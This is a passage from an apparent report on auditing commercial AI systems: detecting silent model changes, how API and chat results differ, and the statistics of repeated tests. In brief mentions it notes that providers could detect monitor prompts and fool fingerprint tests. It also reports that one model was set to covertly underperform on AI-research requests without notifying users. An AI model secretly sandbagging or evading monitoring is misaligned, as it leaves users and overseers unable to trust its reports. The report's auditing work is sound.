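To compare the three methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its AUC, which is the probability that it gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

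| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so it is unclear which detects changes better overall, but log-probability tracking costs over two thousand times less. It also reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed one in sixteen to be deleted and model equality testing needed one in two. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of extra training that changes the weights very little. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the biggest commercial systems.

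### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025. At that frequency, a test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 samples with the next and raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

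| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 13 | 3.0 | 1 |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The host decides how to run these models, so their behavior can change even though the weights are public. The high share partly reflects which endpoints were tested. About four-fifths were at companies other than OpenAI, xAI and Azure, and would have produced most of the alarms in any case.

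The changes remain "suspected" because no provider confirmed one. The researchers wrote to four companies about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The absence of alarms on OpenAI's endpoints in 6.9 endpoint-years is probably not just luck. At the average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, they would have had about six changes. The result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

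These rates also give a rough estimate of the risk that a system will change during an ordinary audit. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years. If the six systems in the February news audit changed at that rate, there was about a 6% chance that at least one changed during the fourteen days, counting only changes large enough for this method to detect. A tester can check for such changes cheaply by sending the one-letter prompt before, during and after the audit, over the same route and with the same settings.

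### A quiet monitor and a changed audit

Facchini's audit found that the pattern of GPT-4.1's answers had changed between September 2025 and September 2026, while the monitoring found no change at OpenAI. Both results can be correct, because the monitoring data end in December 2025 and leave at least nine months of Facchini's year uncovered. The monitoring may have covered even less of GPT-4.1, because on 24 September 2025, ten days after Facchini's first round, OpenAI began to refuse GPT-4.1 requests for fewer than 16 output tokens when they came through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. OpenAI still accepted such requests on its own API.

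The alarm was also much less sensitive in the field than in the laboratory. An S of 1.0 means that the average token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The change in the worked example above, with an S of 0.15, would have been far too small to trigger it. Because the rule compared each day with the next, it could also have missed a slow drift over several months.

Finally, one of the two studies measured the first token after the letter "x", while the other measured the money offered to start-up founders. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It tested a Claude model under a fixed identifier in June and again in August. One component of the model's yes-no bias had halved while a closely related one had stayed the same, so a single overall figure could have hidden the change.

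### Where outside detection falls short

Few services expose the data that log-probability tracking needs. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

A newer method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), avoids this limit by using prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. With randomness at its lowest setting, the system returns sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. Three draws from an even tie will all match by chance one time in four, so the method uses five such prompts. The draws would match on all five by chance only about once in a thousand times. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and the researchers found usable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints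 they searched. In a 23-day trial, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog accounts for one of these changes. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring service that also works from text alone. The service publishes its results on a website, where a tester could look for changes that occurred during an audit.

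All of these methods need a suitable baseline. *KBF* (2026) distinguishes methods that compare an endpoint with its own past from those that compare it with a trusted reference. The first kind works poorly for resellers that often switch suppliers, because their past is a mixture of systems. The second kind needs a copy of the genuine model, which outsiders don't have for closed systems. A dishonest provider could also recognise the monitor's prompt and handle it differently. *KBF* cites work in which researchers trained a cheaper model to pass fingerprint tests designed for a more expensive one.

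An alarm doesn't identify the cause, since new weights, an edited hidden instruction and a different graphics chip can all shift the same numbers. The change also may not matter to a particular audit. At Chutes, one of the 37 suspected changes altered the tokens returned but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. The sensible response to an alarm is to repeat the audit's own questions.

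Unannounced changes are hardest to detect in chat products, because these show users no log probabilities and offer no control over randomness. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) detected one almost by accident. Every day its researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5, in the chat interface, when its knowledge ended. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. A model's account of itself is poor evidence, but other behaviour changed on the same days. The average length of its comments was 82.5 instead of 71.0, and its average score for proposed reforms fell from 3.67 to 3.41. Its scores for presidential actions hardly moved. An audit of only the presidential actions could have continued with little effect on its results, but an audit of the reforms would have mixed scores from two different systems.

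### What more access would settle

Without asking a provider for access, testers can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines as a fixed control. Suppose a commercial system's score falls from 80 to 74 between two rounds, while the control's falls from 70 to 69. Because the control is unchanged, its one-point drop must come from chance or from something on the tester's side, such as a new version of the judge model that marks the answers. Subtracting that point leaves a drop of about five points in the commercial system's score.

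Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, advise researchers to keep a copy of the weights, note when and where they downloaded them, and report the hardware and software they used. The 34 suspected changes to hosted open-weight models suggest that a hosted copy is no substitute for a saved one. Facchini's study included DeepSeek's open-weight models but accessed them through Together AI, so they could not serve as controls.

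A control can show that the tester's own equipment was not at fault, but not what the provider did. Facchini proposes including a version record in every response, which would help testers find out. With complete records from both years, Facchini could have checked whether OpenAI had replaced GPT-4.1 or only changed how it ran. The record would also need to cover routing, which none of the companies Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses in its responses.

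A version record still depends on the provider's honesty. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm which model produced an answer, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Other schemes need less computation but also require the provider's cooperation. Michaelov and colleagues say that closed providers would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give credible assurances that they were doing both. They knew of no closed provider that did this.

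Assessors working inside a company, if allowed to see its deployment records, could find out whether it changed anything on the day a monitor raised an alarm, and whether the cause was new weights, a filter or a faulty server. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. METR used its pilot to assess something different, the risk from misaligned AI agents inside these companies. To help outside testers, embedded assessors would need agreements that cover routine changes to public services and allow them to publish the dates.

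## What default settings and the access route do to a comparison

Two people can use the same model name on the same day and get different systems, because a provider runs several configurations. A programmer who calls a model through the API usually gets it without hidden instructions or memory. Someone who opens the chat product usually gets both, often with web search as well, and may get a different model depending on their plan. These differences can affect a comparison even if no provider changes anything during the test.

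### What "default" covers

The same setting often has one default in the API and another in the chat product.

| Setting | API request that specifies nothing | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | provider's value, which the tester can change on some models | provider's value, usually hidden |
| Reasoning effort | provider's value, usually adjustable | depends on the model or mode the user picks |
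| Hidden instructions | usually none | provider's system prompt |
| Web search and other tools | usually off | often on, and sometimes impossible to switch off |
| Memory of earlier chats | none | often on |
| Subscription tier | customer pays by use | decides which models the user gets, and how much |

Systems run under different conditions when a tester leaves every setting at its default. In its guide to moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns programmers that when a request does not mention reasoning, Opus 5 uses it and Opus 4.8 does not. Comparing the two on their defaults would therefore measure the combined effect of the new model and the new default. The new default could also hurt Opus 5's results, because reasoning counts towards any limit the tester has set on output length, and a limit that was ample without reasoning might cut the answer short.

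In the scores collected for *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, GPT-5.4 averaged about 90% over nine tests on OpenAI's API with reasoning on and 85% with it off. GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 86%, so whether the newer model beat the older one depended on whether its reasoning was on. Reasoning does not always raise scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about four points from it on a test of social bias and lost about four on a test of common sense.

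### Defaults or matched settings

A tester can respond to this in two defensible ways.

| | Defaults as users meet them | Settings matched as far as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Which system does better for people who change nothing? | Which model does better under similar conditions? |
| Who needs the answer | consumers, journalists, regulators | developers and researchers who choose their own settings |
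| Main weakness | one provider may simply spend more computation on each answer | providers lock some settings, and few people may use the matched configuration |

In the notation for scores, c stands for the settings. The default design fixes c at whatever each provider chose, so its value can differ between systems, while the matched design is meant to use the same value for all of them.

Testers often can't match settings across systems because a provider doesn't allow the value they want. For Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning is always on, and Anthropic's API returns an error if a request tries to disable it. The same API rejects some values for temperature. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library that passes requests to many providers, any temperature other than the default produces an error for Fable 5.1. A tester who wants to run every system at temperature zero, or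 every system without reasoning, has to leave these models out or make an exception for them. The February news audit made such exceptions, setting temperature to zero only where the provider allowed it.

Intermediaries can drop a setting without returning an error, so a tester may not notice that the settings no longer match. OpenRouter, for example, ignores temperature settings for Claude Opus 4.7. Until 22 June 2026, it also ignored its own standard setting for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models. If a tester requested "low" effort for every system through OpenRouter that spring, the logged requests would have matched, but those Claude models would have run at whatever effort Anthropic had chosen.

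Even where every system accepts the same value, the value may not mean the same thing. Temperature controls how the software turns a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities:

**probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)**

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens. If their raw scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. If another model's scores for the same tokens differ by 3, the higher-scoring token has a 95% chance at T = 1 and 99.8% at T = 0.5. The second model is therefore far more predictable than the first at the same temperature.

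Reasoning effort is even harder to match because it has no common unit. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash offer named levels such as low, medium and high, while Claude Haiku 4.5 takes a budget in tokens. "Medium" at OpenAI may not mean the same amount of work as "medium" at Google. A tester could instead match the systems on cost or waiting time, which may be closer to what a customer cares about, but matching on cost would give a cheaper model more tokens than an expensive one.

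For a claim about products, defaults are the better starting point because most people never change them. A fair report would also give the cost and time of each answer, so that readers can see when a provider leads because its system used more computation. Running both designs is better if the budget allows, because it shows whether the order of the systems depends on the tester's choice of design. If it does, a developer knows which setting to examine.

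### The same questions through the API and the chat product

Most published scores come from the API because it is much easier to automate, but most readers know the chat product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford University measured the difference between the two. Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, they put the same questions to seven systems (two from ChatGPT, three from Claude and two from Gemini) through both the API and the chat interface.

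The researchers took several steps to make the routes comparable. Their software waited until every chat window and API connection was ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds, so that an update during the study would be unlikely to affect only one route. They repeated every question five times, always in a new chat, with memory and personalisation off. They switched off tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so they began every Gemini prompt, on both routes, with a request not to use it. The software also avoided pasting text, because one chat product turned long pasted prompts into file attachments.

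The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six test general abilities such as school mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge, and for these the researchers used a condensed set of 858 questions instead of the original 28,659. The other three are BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes; AA-Omniscience, which tests expert knowledge; and AITA, which tests for flattery. AITA uses pairs of posts about personal disputes, in which the writer is right in one post and wrong in the other. A system that sides with the writer both times loses the mark.

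All seven systems scored higher through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6).

| System | API lead (points) | Largest lead on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 19.0 (WinoGrande, common sense) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 19.0 (AITA) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 28.4 (AITA) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 10.8 (AITA) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 (AITA) |
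| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 8.7 (TruthfulQA, common misconceptions) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 7.8 (AITA) |

The gap between API and chat scores averaged 3.4 points but varied widely by benchmark. It was about 12 points on AITA and averaged about 2.4 on the other eight. The chat product sometimes did better. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, scored about three points higher in ChatGPT than through the API on both AITA and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Subtracting 3.4 from an API score is therefore not a reliable way to get a chat score. The AITA gap matters in practice because people who want advice about a quarrel are more likely to use a chat product than the API, and on this test six of the seven systems appeared more prone to flattery in chat than through the API.

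The order of the systems also changed. The researchers ranked the seven systems on each benchmark by API score and again by chat score, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. The correlation averaged 0.52 across the benchmarks, ranging from 0.07 on school mathematics, where the systems were nearly tied, to 0.96 on expert knowledge, where their scores were far apart.

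One reversal involved two of OpenAI's own systems on BBQ:

| Route | GPT-5.3 Instant (%) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 91.5 | 92.8 | GPT-5.4, by 1.3 points |
| ChatGPT | 93.9 | 90.8 | GPT-5.3, by 3.1 points |

With 200 questions, these leads amount to about three and six questions. As a side check, the researchers also ran the BBQ questions with GPT-5.3 Instant from three ChatGPT accounts on the same plan, and it scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The spread could be chance (p = 0.08), but it is as large as GPT-5.3's lead in the chat product. A tester who had only the second account would have found the two systems level.

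Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the access route can lower scores as much as going back a full model version. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower on average in chat than through the API, while GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differed by 4.5 points when both ran through the API. The sizes are similar, but the analogy is loose because the 4.5 figure counts differences in either direction. GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning off in the version comparison and scored below GPT-5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks, so going back a version would usually have raised the score.

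The main caveat is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that the chat product and the API ran the same model. The researchers matched each chat product to the closest API name they could find in public documents. For GPT-5.3 Instant, that name was `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, which, judging by its form, is an alias. If a company runs a smaller or older version of a model in its chat product, part of the gap comes from the model rather than from anything around it. The study therefore measures the error in using an API score to describe a chat product, but cannot show what causes it.

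The researchers also decline to compare providers, because their five ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, three Claude Pro accounts and three Google AI Pro accounts are not on equivalent plans. Their rank correlations mix systems from all three companies, so different plans might have produced a figure other than 0.52. But the correlation only measures how well the order on one route matches the order on the other, which is possible even if neither order ranks the companies fairly.

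### Trying to reproduce the chat product

The gap between the API and the chat product would matter much less if a tester could make the API behave like the product by copying its settings. Wang and colleagues tried this with hidden instructions, randomness and reasoning effort.

For the hidden instructions, they used versions of the providers' system prompts that people had circulated publicly, and added them to API requests for five systems. When differences in either direction count, the average gap moved only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The prompts did change the answers, but often in the wrong direction or by too much, as the flattery test shows:

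| System | API alone (%) | API with circulated prompt (%) | Chat product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

Only GPT-5.4 came close to its chat score. The prompt made Claude Opus less prone to flattery, although the chat product was more prone to it than the plain API. On HellaSwag, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88.3% through the API and 91.3% in ChatGPT, but 63.0% through the API with the leaked prompt. Leaked prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the experiment doesn't rule out the real system prompts as a cause. It does show that adding a leaked prompt to an API test is a poor substitute for testing the product.

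The other settings made little difference. Changing temperature or top-p (which limits the choice to the most probable tokens) produced no significant change in any of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Raising reasoning effort from low to high produced a significant change in one of eight, of 2.2 points. These trials covered only BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gap between routes was already modest. The study did not test whether any setting explains its largest gap, Claude Haiku's 28 points on AITA. Haiku was not among the five systems with a circulated prompt, and AITA was not among the benchmarks used to test the other settings. An ordinary setting could therefore still explain some of the biggest differences.

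Such experiments cannot test every explanation, because an outsider cannot see whether the chat product runs on separate servers, whether the company is testing a variant on some users, or whether a filter edits the answer before it appears. Testing the chat product directly avoids guessing, but it is slow and fragile. The researchers limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and they note that providers' terms may restrict automated use of the chat window.

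### A safety audit with different models on each route

The chat product does not always do worse. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University tested whether four chatbots would produce harmful content in six categories that a proposed Canadian law, Bill C-34, would cover. In May and June 2026, they held 60 test conversations per route, in English and French. They counted how many ended with the system fully producing the harmful content, so a lower count means a safer result.

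| Product | Model tested through API | Harmful content, API | Model behind the web app | Harmful content, web app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.3-chat | 62% | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) | 38% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62% | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) | 67% |
| Claude | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% |
| Meta AI | no public API | – | not identified | 5% |

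ChatGPT and Gemini tied when tested through the API, but in the consumer apps ChatGPT produced the harmful content in 23 conversations and Gemini in 40. A regulator who saw only the API results would have had no reason to treat the two products differently.

ChatGPT's lower rate could come from safety measures that OpenAI adds to its app, from a difference in models, or from both, and Steel and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. The audit used a free account, and the app mostly ran GPT-5.3-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5.3-chat that the researchers had tested through the API. Sometimes the app started a conversation with the more powerful GPT-5.5 and switched to the smaller model partway through. The researchers had chosen GPT-5.3-chat because its abilities lie between those of the app's two models, which is a reasonable compromise, but the models still differ. If OpenAI sells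 API access to the models in the app, testing those directly would narrow the possibilities.

The comparison between routes is cleaner for Claude, since both used Haiku 4.5, but the difference was one conversation against four, too few to interpret. Meta AI's routes can't be compared because it had no API. Its filter blocked 87% of the conversations, mostly at harmless opening messages, and nobody could measure how the model would have behaved without it. The API tests also went through OpenRouter, which may pass a request to another host, so the API results might not exactly match those from the companies' own services.

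This uncertainty doesn't weaken the finding about what users with free accounts encountered in those weeks, because the choice of a smaller model is part of the product, just as a filter is. It does matter to anyone who wants to know why the app did better, for example to decide whether other companies should copy its safeguards, and to paying customers, who may get a different model. The Stanford study, which finished in the same month that the Canadian one began, also tested "ChatGPT", but it used GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking on an Enterprise plan, so the two studies tested different systems.

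### Requests that another model answers by design

The auditors found ChatGPT's switches by recording which model the app reported. Sometimes the provider builds routing into the product and announces it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, filters checked each request for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and of attempts to copy the model's abilities. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request that a filter flagged. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that users would see a notice each time.

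A rate that low would hardly affect the score on a general quiz, but rerouting could decide the result of a specialised test. Anthropic had deliberately made the filters broad, and they sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so a biology test of "Fable 5" in the chat app was largely a test of the older model.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that automatic switching is on by default in the apps but off on the API, where a flagged request is refused unless the customer has arranged a substitute. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the API returns such a refusal as a successful response, not an error, so a script that checks only for errors could record it as an ordinary wrong answer.

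Suppose a science test has 100 questions and the filters flag 30 of them. Fable 5 would get 90% of any set of these questions right, and Opus 4.8 would get 80%.

| Route and scoring | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| App, with switching on | 70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.8 | 87% |
| API, refusals count as wrong | 70 × 0.9 + 0 | 63% |
| API, refusals left out | (70 × 0.9) / 70 | 90% |

A rival that scored 85% on the same questions would rank below "Fable 5" in the first and third rows and well above it in the second. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is what an app user gets, the second is what a programmer gets without a substitute, and the third is an estimate of the model's ability on the questions it was allowed to answer.

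The switch can also affect later questions, because the app stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation. A tester who asks fifty questions in one chat may get Fable 5 for the first ten and Opus for the other forty. Wang and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by opening a new chat and selecting the model again before every question. The filters also check search results, files and stored memory, so a page found by the search could trigger a switch even if the question is harmless.

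The substitute model has changed since launch. By autumn, flagged questions about biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still went to Opus 4.8. A rise in "Fable 5's" biology score between June and October could therefore have come entirely from the substitute. Anthropic also updated its biology filter on its own services on 6 August, before the change reached Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. For a time, the result could therefore depend on where the tester bought access.

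One restriction at launch was not visible in the answers. Anthropic had written in its safety report that Fable 5 would "limit effectiveness" on some requests about developing advanced AI models, without notifying the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company dropped the secrecy within days, after an outcry from researchers. The developer Simon Willison quotes the new policy, under which these requests visibly go to Opus 4.8 and the API gives a reason for each refusal. Someone who tested Fable 5 on AI research in its first days without having read the safety report could easily have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability.

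### Accounts and memory

A chat product can also answer differently depending on who is asking, because many products now store facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations. Steel and colleagues found memory switched on by default in most of the four products they tested, and in some they could not reliably turn it off. If an audit reuses an account, the answer to the fortieth question may depend on the previous thirty-nine. Steel and colleagues searched their transcripts for references to earlier chats and found none, though memory could still have influenced answers that made no such reference.

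Using a new account for every conversation would solve this, but phone checks and other anti-bot measures make it hard to open accounts in bulk. Wang and colleagues rotated their five trials among a small pool of accounts, used a fresh browser profile for each trial, and disabled every personalisation setting they could find. Such precautions make a test easier to repeat but less like ordinary use, since a regular customer has months of stored history and has probably never opened the settings page. Earlier research by two of the Stanford authors found that the same prompt could get different responses from a plain model call and from a real user's session in ChatGPT or Gemini.

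A test from clean accounts describes what a new user would get. To learn what established users get, a tester could recruit volunteers to ask the same questions from their own accounts, then report both the average score and the spread across accounts. If the tester uses only one account per product, a difference in scores could come from the accounts rather than the products.

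## Why the same test gives different results when it is repeated

Two identical requests can get different answers even if they come from the same account, minutes apart, and the provider has updated nothing in between. A tester who runs a comparison once therefore sees only one of many scores that the same systems could have produced that day. To interpret a gap between two systems, or a change between two months, the tester has to know how much the scores vary when the same test is repeated on unchanged systems.

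### Why temperature zero is not enough

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws, should make the draws repeatable. But these settings only control how the software picks a token based on the probabilities, which can shift slightly from one request to the next.

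*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and his employer, the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software groups its additions differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a tester can neither see nor control.

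Rounding differences usually have no visible effect, but they can change the answer when two tokens are almost tied. Horace He's team asked an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the team switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. That software was slower. In a separate speed test, its best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

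Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the batch size, the number of graphics chips or the type of chip can change a model's answers even at temperature zero. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. A provider that runs one model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, could therefore return different answers without changing the model.

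Lowering the temperature also changes what the test measures. Suppose a model answers one true/false question correctly 60% of the time at temperature 1, and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic paper on the statistics of AI tests, Miller (2024) works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. At temperature 1, the variance of a question's score is 1/12 from differences between questions plus 1/6 from randomness in the answers, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from differences between questions. A single run is therefore as uncertain as before, and repeating it no longer reduces that uncertainty.

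### Fourteen deployments and seventy prompts

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, October 2026) shows how much this variation matters in current commercial systems. Suzuki gave seven models a task that a regulator or manufacturer might want to automate. Each prompt contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement, such as the number of meters a study should include. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence.

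Suzuki tested seven models, each through its maker's API and through a cloud platform, for a total of fourteen deployments. Suzuki sent each deployment the same 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days, requesting temperature zero and a fixed seed wherever the provider accepted them. Eight deployments rejected temperature zero, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero, and through Anthropic's API it still changed its label on four prompts.

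Ten of the fourteen deployments changed at least one label within the first day, and twelve did over both days. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run and "Not satisfied" in the next, citing different studies in the same document. The other three runs that day gave "Cannot determine".

The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, whose label changed within a day. Suzuki measured the reduced-reasoning condition a few days after the default one.

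| Model | Default reasoning: maker's API | Default reasoning: cloud platform | Reduced reasoning: maker's API | Reduced reasoning: cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 0 | no reasoning used | no reasoning used |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 10 | not allowed | not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 10 | not allowed | not allowed |
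| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 14 | 24 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 18 | 42 | 43 |

Turning the reasoning down made the labels less stable in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. This is surprising, since longer reasoning gives small differences more room to grow. The explanation may be that different reasoning paths often lead to the same conclusion, while a model that answers at once has no chance to correct a poor start. Suzuki tested the models from outside and does not attribute the variation to a cause. For GPT-6 Luna, part of the increase in instability may have arisen because 53 of 1,400 calls reached the output limit before producing a usable answer, and the study counted each of these as a change.

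A deployment with a zero in the table may still be unstable. If a model had a 45% chance of departing from its usual label in each run, it would still give that label five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ = 0.05). The study also did not measure accuracy, so a stable label may be wrong.

Suzuki also ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on one server and sent it eight requests at a time. With fixed-order arithmetic, all 350 answers matched those from earlier runs. Without it, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on five. Suzuki's employer sells a repeatable assessment system built on this method, so it benefits if commercial services look unreliable. But the server test changed only one setting, and its result matched the earlier one from Thinking Machines.

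Changes like these are serious for a manufacturer that relies on the label for one device. They matter less for an average over many questions, because some answers change from wrong to right while others change from right to wrong. How well these changes cancel out depends on the number of questions and runs.

### The margin on a five-point gap

Suppose systems A and B each answer the same 200 questions once. A gets 168 right (84%) and B gets 158 (79%).

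| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 148 | 20 | 168 |
| A wrong | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

The usual measure of a score's uncertainty is its standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the one the system would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a share *p* of right answers to *n* questions, it is

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

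A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side. To get the margin for a gap between two independent scores, the tester adds the squared standard errors and takes the square root:

**1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 200) = 0.076, or 7.6 points**

On this calculation the true gap could lie anywhere from −2.6 to 12.6 points. But the calculation treats the scores as if A and B had answered different questions, so that A might have drawn an easy set and B a hard one. They answered the same questions, and most of that luck affects both equally. A paired analysis removes the shared part by taking the difference on each question. That difference is +1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The systems disagreed on 30 questions (15%), and the average difference is 0.05, so the margin is

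**1.96 × √((0.15 − 0.05²) / 200) = 0.053, or 5.3 points**

Pairing requires no extra testing and here narrows the margin of error as much as doubling the number of questions would. It helps whenever the two systems tend to get the same questions wrong. Miller recommends it whenever two models have answered the same questions.

Even so, the paired interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points and just includes zero. If A and B were equally good, each of the 30 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about one time in ten. This is some evidence for A, but not enough to rule out a tie at the usual 5% level.

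Comparing more than two systems also increases the chance that some pair will look different by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons.

### More runs or more questions

The tester could now run the 200 questions again. Whether this helps depends on where the uncertainty comes from. For *n* questions with *K* runs each, the variance of an average is

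**variance = (variation between questions + variation within questions / K) / n**

A's score could change between tests because a different set of 200 questions might suit A less well (between-question variance) and because A might answer the same question differently next time (within-question variance). Asking each question *K* times divides only the within-question variance by *K*.

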